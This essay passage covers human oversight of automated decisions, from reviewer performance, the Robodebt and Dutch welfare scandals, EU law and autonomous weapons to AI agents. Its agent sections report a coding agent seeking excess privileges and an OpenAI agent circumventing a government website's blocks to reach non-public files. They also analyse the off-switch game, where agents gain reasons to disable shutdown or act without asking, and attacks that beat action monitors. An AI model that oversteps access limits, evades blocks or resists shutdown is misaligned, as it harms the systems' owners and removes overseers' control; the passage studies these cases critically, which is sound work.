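Overseers are especially helped by having facts that the machine lacks or has wrong. In 2020 Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A software fault had produced some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault. They could notice when a score did not fit because they had other information about the family, including what the caller had said, which a reviewer who sees only the score would not have.

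Reviewers also need enough time to use the facts. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had used software to reject more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account of its process, but nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not, though some of the difference is presumably the time the repair took.

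In that study, skill in the underlying work also mattered more than familiarity with AI. Beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. The study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures are uncertain. People who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than those who seldom did. This supports Bainbridge's advice to keep overseers in practice at the work itself. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend regular exercises without AI.

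Motivating reviewers to check is harder. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots in a simulator and found that telling them they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors. But careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable, so an employer cannot count on the same result from telling reviewers they are responsible.

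Reviewers may also have good reasons not to intervene. Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, remarked in the National Academies' *The Ethics of Automation* that overriding a machine and then being wrong is "a huge risk". An employee who reverses a good decision can't blame the software, as they could if they had approved a bad one. Mitchell and colleagues recommend dropping productivity targets that penalize careful review, and not assigning reviews to anyone who benefits when the machine's output is approved.

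It also helps if reviewers can see that their work has an effect. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors found the work repetitive and doubted that their comments changed anything, understandably, since the university used the comments to update the assistant only once. A redesigned screen made the work more interesting and let the tutors share cases with one another, but did not remove their doubts.

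An organisation can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting known ones, which may also improve their performance. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to look for a T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the displays. Students found more of the real targets when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T and pointed it out after each answer. In a further experiment, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real ones, so planting obvious errors would probably do little to help reviewers find subtle ones.

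Many countries already require something like this at airports. Software adds fake images of guns or explosives to X-rays of real bags, then tells the screener that the threat was fake. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must retrain. But planted errors measure only what reviewers miss. To find out how often reviewers reverse correct decisions, an organisation would need someone else to re-examine a sample of their reversals.

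## Which decisions should stay with people even if machines decide well?

Good oversight can reduce a machine's mistakes, but some objections to automated decisions would remain even if the machine made none. A defendant might prefer a judge to a more accurate computer because a judge has to listen and give reasons. Most such objections support having people write the rules and hear appeals more than they support having a person make every decision. The decision to kill someone is the clearest exception. Welfare scandals in Australia and the Netherlands are a useful test because people were involved in both and still let a bad rule ruin lives.

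### Reasons and a chance to object

OQ, the refused borrower, wanted to know how SCHUFA had arrived at her score; she did not complain that its scores were inaccurate on average. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argued in 2022 that people have a right to explanations from institutions with power over them. Without explanations, they can't plan around the rules or defend themselves when someone applies the rules wrongly.

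One reply is that people's stated reasons are not always their real ones. A loan officer who dislikes an applicant's accent may sincerely blame the applicant's income. Software can also give useful reasons even when nobody can put its whole workings into words. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, surveys research on counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have had to be different for them to get another result. The software looks for the smallest change that would be enough:

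minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ t

Here x is the applicant's actual details, x′ is an altered version, d measures how far apart they are, f is the score and t is the pass mark. Suppose a lender gives 2 points for every €1,000 of income, subtracts 5 for each missed payment, and requires 60 to pass. An applicant who earns €30,000 and has missed two payments scores 60 − 10 = 50. They would have passed with an income of €35,000 or no missed payments.

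The designer's weighting of euros against missed payments determines which of these changes counts as smaller. The advice may also be useless, since a person can't undo a payment missed last year. Ji notes that later researchers therefore look for changes that are within the person's control and achievable in practice.

Even good advice of this sort only tells people how to get a different result next time. It doesn't help someone who thinks the first result was wrong. If the missed payments belong to a stranger with the same name, the record needs correcting, which software might manage. If the applicant missed them while in hospital and thinks they shouldn't count, the complaint is about the rule, and only the people responsible for the rule can answer it. This is a strong argument for an appeal to a person who can change the result, but a weaker one for having a person make the first decision.

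### Mercy and the exceptional case

Aristotle observed that laws are general and that some cases fall outside what the lawmaker had in mind. He thought a good judge decides such a case as the lawmaker would have if present. He compared this to the flexible lead ruler that builders on Lesbos bent to the shape of a stone. The objection to machines is that they apply the same fixed rule to everyone, even in cases the rule's makers didn't foresee.

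A judge who shows mercy may agree that the rule applies and the prediction is right, but still spare a man from prison because he is looking after a dying child. This goes beyond the case of the professor's broken leg, which made a prediction wrong.

Today's AI systems can read a letter about the dying child, and their designers can tell them to take it into account. People show mercy unevenly, as the judges in Kentucky did with Black and white defendants. Sometimes they aren't free to show it, because US laws that set minimum sentences can force a judge to impose a prison term that the judge considers unjust.

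Mercy depends on someone having the authority to depart from the rule, but that person need not hear every case. With pardons, for example, a president or governor considers a small number of cases after the courts have finished. The right cases are hard to find because the people who most need an exception may be the least able to ask for one. Software could help by passing unusual cases to a person.

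Someone might still say that mercy is valuable only when a fellow human chooses it, so a machine's mercy would lack that value even if it passed the same sentences as a human judge. But a defendant choosing between a shorter sentence from a machine and a longer one from a person might not find this very persuasive.

### Government by algorithm

Another objection applies when the decision-maker is the state. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher, who also described the retribution gap, used the word "algocracy" for a form of government in which algorithms make or constrain public decisions. He based his argument on the philosopher David Estlund's objection to rule by experts, which is that knowing the right answer does not by itself give anyone the authority to impose it on others. Roughly, Danaher argued that:

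1. Public decisions are legitimate only if citizens can take part in making them and can understand how the government reaches them.
2. Algorithms that hardly anyone understands make both harder.
3. So a government that relies on them loses legitimacy, even if its decisions improve.

Danaher considered two responses and was pessimistic about both. Citizens could resist such systems by keeping them out of government, but they would lose the benefits. They could instead accommodate the systems, for example by having people review them or by using technology to improve citizens' own understanding, but he doubted this would be enough.

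The first premise may be too demanding. Few citizens understand their country's tax code, and they hold governments to account mainly by questioning ministers and voting. A published formula may give them more to question than officials' unwritten habits do. In August 2020, after the government had cancelled school exams in England because of the pandemic, the exams regulator used a statistical model to set grades and published its method. The model lowered nearly 40% of the A-level grades that teachers had proposed. Students protested, and the government abandoned the results four days after releasing them.

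The students had advantages that most people facing an automated decision lack. The results affected hundreds of thousands of families on the same morning, and anyone could read how the model worked. Danaher's argument is much more convincing when the rule is secret, or when the people it affects are poor, scattered and unaware of one another.

### Huq's alternative

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that there is no general right to a human decision. He considers four possible grounds for one and finds none sufficient: accuracy across the whole population, the individual's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the complaint that machines do not properly reason about each case, and harm to other people. He would limit the use of predictive tools according to what they can technically do. Within those limits, he proposes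 a right, enforceable in court, to "a well-calibrated machine decision". Courts would use this right to deal with most worries about due process, privacy and discrimination.

In statistics, a score is calibrated if it matches how often the event happens:

P(event | score = s) = s

If a program is calibrated, one in five defendants with a 20% risk score should fail to return to court. Calibration alone is not enough, because a program could give every defendant a 15% score and be perfectly calibrated if 15% of them miss court, yet be no help in deciding whom to release. Huq's right therefore has to include other standards.

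Some reasonable standards also conflict. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that, for a program that flags people as high-risk:

false alarm rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × c

The false alarm rate is the share of those who would have returned to court that the program flags. In the formula, p is the share of the group who would miss court, v is the share of flagged people who would miss it, and c is the share of those who would miss it that the program flags.

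Suppose that in each of two groups, 60% of the people the tool flags would miss court (v), and it flags 70% of those who would miss court (c). A flag then means the same thing in both groups. If half of the first group would miss court, its false alarm rate is 1 × 0.667 × 0.7, or about 47%. If a fifth of the second group would, its rate is 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.7, or about 12%. Someone who would attend court is therefore four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in the first group as in the second.

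Equalising the false alarm rates would mean giving up equal v or equal c, unless the program raised no false alarms. More data cannot settle which kind of equality matters most, so this choice should stay with people who answer to the public.

Huq is right that a person can fail most of the tests that critics set for machines, but his alternative, a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, is harder to use. While an applicant can tell whether an official listened, checking a system's calibration takes records of thousands of cases. In practice, the right would therefore depend on a regulator or a group lawsuit.

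### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme would have failed almost any test of accuracy. From July 2015 to November 2019, it demanded repayments from current and former welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. ACS's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* explains that recipients had to report their income every fortnight, while the tax office's records gave a yearly total. The software divided that total by 26 and automatically raised a debt if the average did not match what someone had reported.

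Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her income for the year was 13 × 2,000 = A$26,000, so the software assumed that she earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including while she was unemployed. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200, her supposed debt was:

13 × 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = A$5,200

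She owed nothing. The method works for someone whose income is steady all year, but people often claim benefits because their income is not.

The Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. ACS reports that 526,000 people received debt notices, a higher figure presumably because some notices did not rely on averaging. In July 2023, a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the law on how to calculate income, according to a summary by APRA (2024), the country's financial regulator. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted the commission's description of the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor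 legal".

Automation explains the scale of Robodebt. By late 2016 the department was sending about as many letters in a week as it had previously sent in a year. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* points out that the government already used algorithms to find overpayments, and that Robodebt differed because it lacked human oversight. Staff had previously investigated a limited number of mismatches and could ask employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find the records themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier.

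Officials and ministers were responsible for the rest. A clerk could have divided by 26 by hand and produced the same unlawful debts more slowly. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful, but the cabinet approved the scheme the next year without hearing of the warning. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* notes that the government persisted with it for almost three years after heavy public criticism began.

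People could contest these decisions, and some won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that the tribunal rejected averaging in many decisions while the scheme was still running. But the tribunal did not publish its lower-level decisions, and the department did not appeal to the higher level, where a ruling would have been public. So each successful appeal cancelled one debt and left the rule in place for everyone else. The Commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

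### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays working parents a childcare allowance and reclaims anything they were not entitled to. People decided these cases at almost every stage, but that did not protect the parents. In its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), a parliamentary inquiry concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned the next month, and its compensation scheme has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

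Most of the damage came from an all-or-nothing rule. Suppose childcare cost €10,000 a year and the allowance covered 80% of what a parent paid. A parent who received €8,000 but paid the nursery only €9,500 was entitled to €7,600. The tax office could demand back the whole €8,000 instead of the €400 overpaid. It also labelled many parents as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders, which usually barred them from a normal repayment plan.

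Software helped choose whom to investigate. From 2013, a self-learning model gave applications a risk score, and staff checked those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the staff got no information about why a score was high. The Dutch data protection authority found that the tax office had broken the law and discriminated by using whether applicants were Dutch as a risk factor. In May 2018, the office still held data on the second nationality of about 1.4 million people, which it should have deleted years earlier. The authority fined it €2.75 million.

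An audit of the kind Huq proposes might have caught the use of nationality, but it would not have changed the all-or-nothing rule, which came from the tax office's own reading of the law. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld that reading until October 2019. Its judges could hear about each family's situation but believed the law left them no room for leniency. Some of the worst cases started with human investigators rather than the risk model. In 2014, a team of investigators stopped payments to several hundred families who used the same childcare agency.

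Parents who tried to find out what they had done wrong fared no better than OQ. When some finally obtained their files in 2019, officials had blacked out page after page.

Neither scandal is good evidence that a human decision would have saved the victims. The Dutch parents needed a law that allowed partial repayment and exceptions for hardship, and the Australians needed a government that obeyed its own tribunals. But the scandals do suggest another reason to keep people involved, which is that employees can notice an unjust rule and object to it. If software handled every case, fewer employees could do so. In 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Australia, warned her superiors that Robodebt was treating people unfairly. In the same year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the Dutch tax office, advised it in writing that it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents. Managers ignored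 both women, but the women's evidence later helped establish what had happened.

### What EU law requires

AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes Article 22 of the GDPR as a general ban on fully automated decisions, with exceptions. A company that automates a decision on the basis of a contract or the customer's explicit consent must let the customer give their side, contest the decision and have a person intervene. Legislation that authorises automated decisions must provide suitable safeguards.

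The SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 extended the ban to scores like OQ's. A second judgment, in February 2025, concerned a phone company that refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. A company such as SCHUFA can therefore no longer refuse an explanation just by calling its method a trade secret. It must show the information it wants to protect to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

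In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the new text would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states, negotiating through the Council of the EU, seem to have partly agreed. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed an early Council text that appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure.

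The Council of the EU's draft *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (June 2026) keeps the right not to be subject to automated decisions but makes one important concession to business. An automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. At present, a bank customer can argue that automation isn't necessary because the bank could employ someone to read the application. That argument would fail under the draft, although the customer could still ask for a person to intervene afterwards.

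The Council took the draft off its agenda at the end of June after Germany and several other countries asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus*. The member states reached a common position on 21 October. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), the main changes concern cookies, AI training and the reporting of data breaches. Neither mentions automated decisions, so the June draft remains the best guide to what governments want on them.

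The October position is not law. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it and that the European Parliament should settle its own position in February. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) warns that any line could change before the two sides reach a deal.

A separate law, the AI Act, requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. These include software that scores people's creditworthiness, ranks job applicants or assesses whether someone qualifies for public benefits. Under Article 14, companies must design such systems so that overseers can understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override the output, and stop the system. For some uses of face recognition, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

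Awareness of automation bias is a weak remedy, given how often trained people still miss a machine's errors. In any case, these duties do not apply yet. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council approved amendments to the Act on 29 June, and they took effect in July. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, gives the new dates:

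| High-risk systems | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| AI used as a safety component in regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of companies, and complains that the amendments introduced a delay without fixing the problem. For someone in OQ's position, the delay means relying mainly on the GDPR for 16 more months.

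### Britain's looser rule

Britain has already gone further than the Council proposes. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection rules took effect in February 2026, organisations can automate significant decisions on almost any lawful basis. The old restrictions remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. An organisation must tell people about an automated decision and let them respond, contest it and have a person intervene.

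This replaces most of the protection before a decision with protection after it. There is a reasonable case for that, since a careful appeal is probably worth more than a hurried signature on every decision. But as Robodebt shows, an organisation can lose one appeal after another and keep its rule, so the British approach needs a regulator that looks for patterns in successful appeals and can make the organisation change the rule.

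### Killing on a machine's choice

Robert Sparrow objected to autonomous weapons because there might be nobody to hold responsible for the deaths they caused. In 2013, Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the UN, objected on different grounds, arguing that a decision to kill should involve a human being who considers the life at stake. A machine that matches someone to a target profile treats them as an object, and they cannot appeal to anyone's humanity. This objection would hold even if a general accepted full responsibility and the machine never hit the wrong person.

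Ordinary weapons complicate Heyns's argument. A gunner who shells a set of coordinates 20 kilometres away never sees the people there, and a landmine kills whoever steps on it. If an autonomous weapon killed half as many civilians as soldiers would, it is hard to see how dying at the hands of soldiers would give the additional victims more dignity. But the gunner's commander has at least decided to attack that place at that time, for a reason. The argument is therefore strongest against weapons that search an area and pick out individual people by their appearance or behaviour, and has little force against a ship's gun that shoots down missiles.

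Pope Leo XIV takes a broader position. On 30 October 2026 he told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, as Catholic World News reports in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). This would include bail decisions, where Huq's argument supports the opposite conclusion. It would also include a driverless car's decision to brake, so oversight cannot always mean that a person approves each choice. For decisions to kill, though, Heyns would want more than a person watching a screen.

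Diplomats usually discuss the problem in terms of "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. The phrase has attracted wide support partly because it has no agreed definition. *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement from the International Committee of the Red Cross, urges governments to act now to preserve such control.

In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered one of the more precise accounts of meaningful human control, which sets two conditions. First, the weapon must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts, for example by holding fire when a soldier surrenders. Second, at least one person involved in designing or using it must understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for its effects.

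On this account, approving each shot is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful control. An officer who has a few seconds to approve each name on a target list, and sees only the name, has little meaningful control. A naval crew that switches on a defensive gun in open water may have much more, even though the gun then fires by itself, because the crew knows what the gun will shoot at and that no civilians are nearby. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second covers 6 kilometres in 20 seconds, which leaves little time to discuss each shot.

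The Red Cross has proposed similar rules since 2021. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or have effects their users cannot predict, and to restrict the rest by type of target, area, duration and situation. United States policy is looser. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which allows a weapon to choose its own targets in some circumstances.

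Governments discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under a UN convention on conventional weapons before agreeing, on 21 November 2026, to start developing rules. Experts have two years to draft a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), but governments left open whether it will be legally binding. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, notes that the convention's 128 member states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes that failure to opposition from the United States and Russia.

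Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* shows how many countries wanted a binding treaty. The UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons works by consensus, so a few military powers can block a treaty there. The 98 could negotiate one elsewhere, as other governments did for landmines in 1997, but it would bind only the countries that joined. The United States and Russia never joined the landmine treaty.

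## How much should AI agents be allowed to decide on their own?

Governments can at least describe limits on an autonomous weapon, such as what it may attack, where and for how long. Limits are harder to write for a general-purpose AI agent, which chooses its own steps towards a goal. An agent told to find out why a website is slow and fix it could read files, run tests, rewrite code and restart a server without asking first. People find such agents useful because they don't have to spell out the steps, but this also means they can't be sure what the agent will do.

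### Why agents are hard to test in advance

The collider's trigger can only keep or discard each event, and a driverless taxi mostly steers, brakes and accelerates. An agent with access to a computer can do almost anything a person could do at the keyboard. If it chose among 20 possible actions at each of 50 steps, there would be 20⁵⁰, or about 10⁶⁵, possible sequences. Physicists can test a new trigger rule by replaying recorded events, because the rule cannot change a collision that has already happened. But an agent's early actions change the situation it faces later, so a recording of one run does not reliably show how the next will go.

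Long tasks also give small error rates time to add up. If each action has a chance p of doing harm, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action in n steps is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 1 in 1,000 chance at each of 500 steps, that comes to 39%.

The instructions are usually incomplete too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes what happened when staff at the AI company used its coding agent, Claude Code. Someone asked the agent for read-only access to billing data, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control. In another case, an upload to an internal drive failed, so the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. An automated check stopped both actions. Neither user had forbidden what the agent tried to do, presumably because they hadn't thought of it. Joshua Greene raised this difficulty about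 open-ended orders.

### The off-switch game

One response is to build agents that let people stop them. Norbert Wiener pointed out that an off switch is useless unless someone knows when to press it. An agent also cannot achieve its goal once it is switched off, or, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Almost any goal therefore gives the agent a reason to disable the switch.

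In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2016) asked when a robot would have an incentive to keep its off switch. In their model, the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to decide whether to allow it. The robot is designed to maximize U, the action's value to the person, but is uncertain what U is.

If the person always judges correctly, deferring is better than the robot's best alternative by:

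E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

E means the average over everything the robot thinks possible. In the first term, the person allows the action when U is positive and otherwise stops it, and stopping it is worth 0. The second term is the value of acting at once or switching off, whichever is higher. The difference is never negative because the person's answer only removes bad outcomes.

Suppose an action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 and a 20% chance of being worth −30.

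| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −30 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect overseer | 10 | 0 | 8 |

Real overseers make mistakes. If this one blocks good actions at a rate b and misses bad ones at a rate m, deferring is worth 8 − 8b − 6m. That is more than 2 only if:

8b + 6m < 6

An overseer who blocks 10% of good actions and misses 40% of bad ones passes easily, since 0.8 + 2.4 = 3.2. An overseer who blocks half of the good actions and misses half of the bad ones fails, since 4 + 3 = 7. As an example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

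The robot also has less reason to defer as it becomes more certain. If the chance of a bad action falls from 20% to 1%, acting at once is worth 9.6 and deferring to a perfect overseer is worth 9.9. An overseer who caught every bad action but blocked more than about 3% of good ones would then make things worse. Designers could make the robot less certain than the evidence justifies, but it would then be worse at working out which actions to propose, and so less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from, which is a problem for general-purpose agents because they have many.

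### What critics say about the game

Some critics accept the approach but question its original assumptions. Part of the original analysis assumed that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve and that people err less often when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls such assumptions typically unrealistic and solves the game for any pattern of beliefs and human error, finding that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

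A more damaging criticism is that the robot must have the right kind of uncertainty. Ryan Carey argued in 2018 that a programming mistake could remove the incentive to obey. If the designers leave what people really want off the robot's list of possibilities, the robot may learn nothing from an order to stop, and it may carry on. Another objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference, is that a robot that has learned all it can about people's wishes has nothing more to gain by asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged a related limit. In their game, the robot can learn about U only from the person at the switch. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself.

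*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the person knows everything the robot knows. Without it, even a robot helping a perfectly rational person should sometimes avoid being switched off. For example, an agent may know that a database is an unused copy, while its overseer sees only a request to delete a database and would refuse. Deleting it without asking would serve the overseer better. But an agent that wrongly believed the database was an unused copy would also decide to delete it without asking.

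I think these criticisms show that the game can't guarantee safety, because a guarantee has to hold even when the designers have made a mistake. The game is still useful for deciding when it is worth asking a person. Today's agents don't calculate U this way, and companies mostly rely on training and on checks outside the agent, which don't depend on the agent letting people stop it.

### How much freedom users allow

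Most of the detailed evidence about real use comes from one company. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between messages from the user) compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action ("in the loop") to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed ("on the loop").

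The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand lasted under 25 minutes in early October 2025 and over 45 minutes by January.

Anthropic also sampled almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions. Anthropic's own AI made these estimates without the full context of each action. People were involved less often in complex work (67% of actions) than in the simplest tasks (87%).

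Google DeepMind's figures suggest that AI coding still needs a lot of human steering. In October 2026, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. This human involvement could be anything from rewriting the code to correcting one misunderstanding, so the figure does not show how carefully anyone checked the result.

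### Replacing the person with an automated check

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. A second AI system reviews each action and blocks those it classes as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user.

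Anthropic argued that users were approving 97% of requests, up from the 93% it had reported earlier in the year, and that approval fatigue was probably one reason. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate isn't by itself evidence of a problem. But Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

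In the example from the off-switch game, acting alone is worth 2. Assuming that neither the testers nor the automated check blocked anything good, deferring to the testers would be worth 8 − 6 × 0.864, or about 2.8, so their approval added little. Deferring to the automated check would be worth about 7.3.

Anthropic sells this product. The testers were also not working on projects they cared about, so people may do better with their own files. The company also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These sessions are closer to real life than the test, but users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

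The independent developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He worries more about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. When Apollo Research, a safety company, designed attacks to beat the check, the check still missed 7% of them after improvements.

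Users did pay attention to some requests. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them before starting work, compared with 3% of its requests for individual actions. A plan is easier to disagree with, and people may reject one just because they prefer another approach. Still, this suggests that people contribute more when they judge an agent's overall plan than when they approve each command.

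### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's staff had asked it to research spending on medicine. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), the website repeatedly blocked the agent, which then found a way around the blocks. It read public and non-public files and wrote files to the server.

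Nobody had told the agent to break in. A human researcher who met the same refusals would probably have given up or emailed the department, so OpenAI's staff may not have thought to tell the agent to stop when refused. The agent was also an internal version that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information. The delay was worse:

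| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address meant for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, notices the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its website |
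| 24 September | The prime minister tells the public |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find out what its own agent had done, and another 29 to tell the agency. In *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026), security researcher Ax Sharma says that if one of the best-resourced labs can't detect this in real time, other organisations should assume they can't either without dedicated monitoring.

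Meanwhile, Australia's cybersecurity agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), warned on 24 July about a different OpenAI incident. During a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models had accessed Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models. The agency did not know that an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website five weeks before its warning.

The breach was one of several. Fried and Sabin (2026) wrote in September, in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, that the company was starting a new internal process for reporting such problems. In October it disclosed four more cases. OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

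This case leaves little of a responsibility gap. OpenAI could not have predicted this particular break-in, but it chose to put an agent with reduced safeguards on the public internet and did not watch it closely enough. The Australian government asked for advice on whether anyone had committed an offence.

### Teams of agents

Companies increasingly split large jobs among several agents, which might seem safer because the agents can check one another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Anthropic's models. In one task, a single agent or a team had to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The team had one agent as project manager and eight as programmers.

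The researchers set two goals that conflicted. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. In the test set, 28 of 100 patients had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so even software that treated only 27 patients, all of whom had sepsis, would cost:

(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient

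Each agent or team therefore had to decide how far to favour safety over cost. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's software missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agent's did, a gap of 59 percentage points in the share of cases caught. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the two weakest.

Much of the trouble came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, less likely to discover that it was missing patients, and less likely to fix the error once they had found it. Differences in these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. Each programmer mostly kept to its assigned part, which is usually what people want from an agent.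 This resembles the problem of many hands described by Helen Nissenbaum, except that the agents here were all copies of the same model.

Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. The best remedy combined written safety requirements with one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and able to change any part of it.

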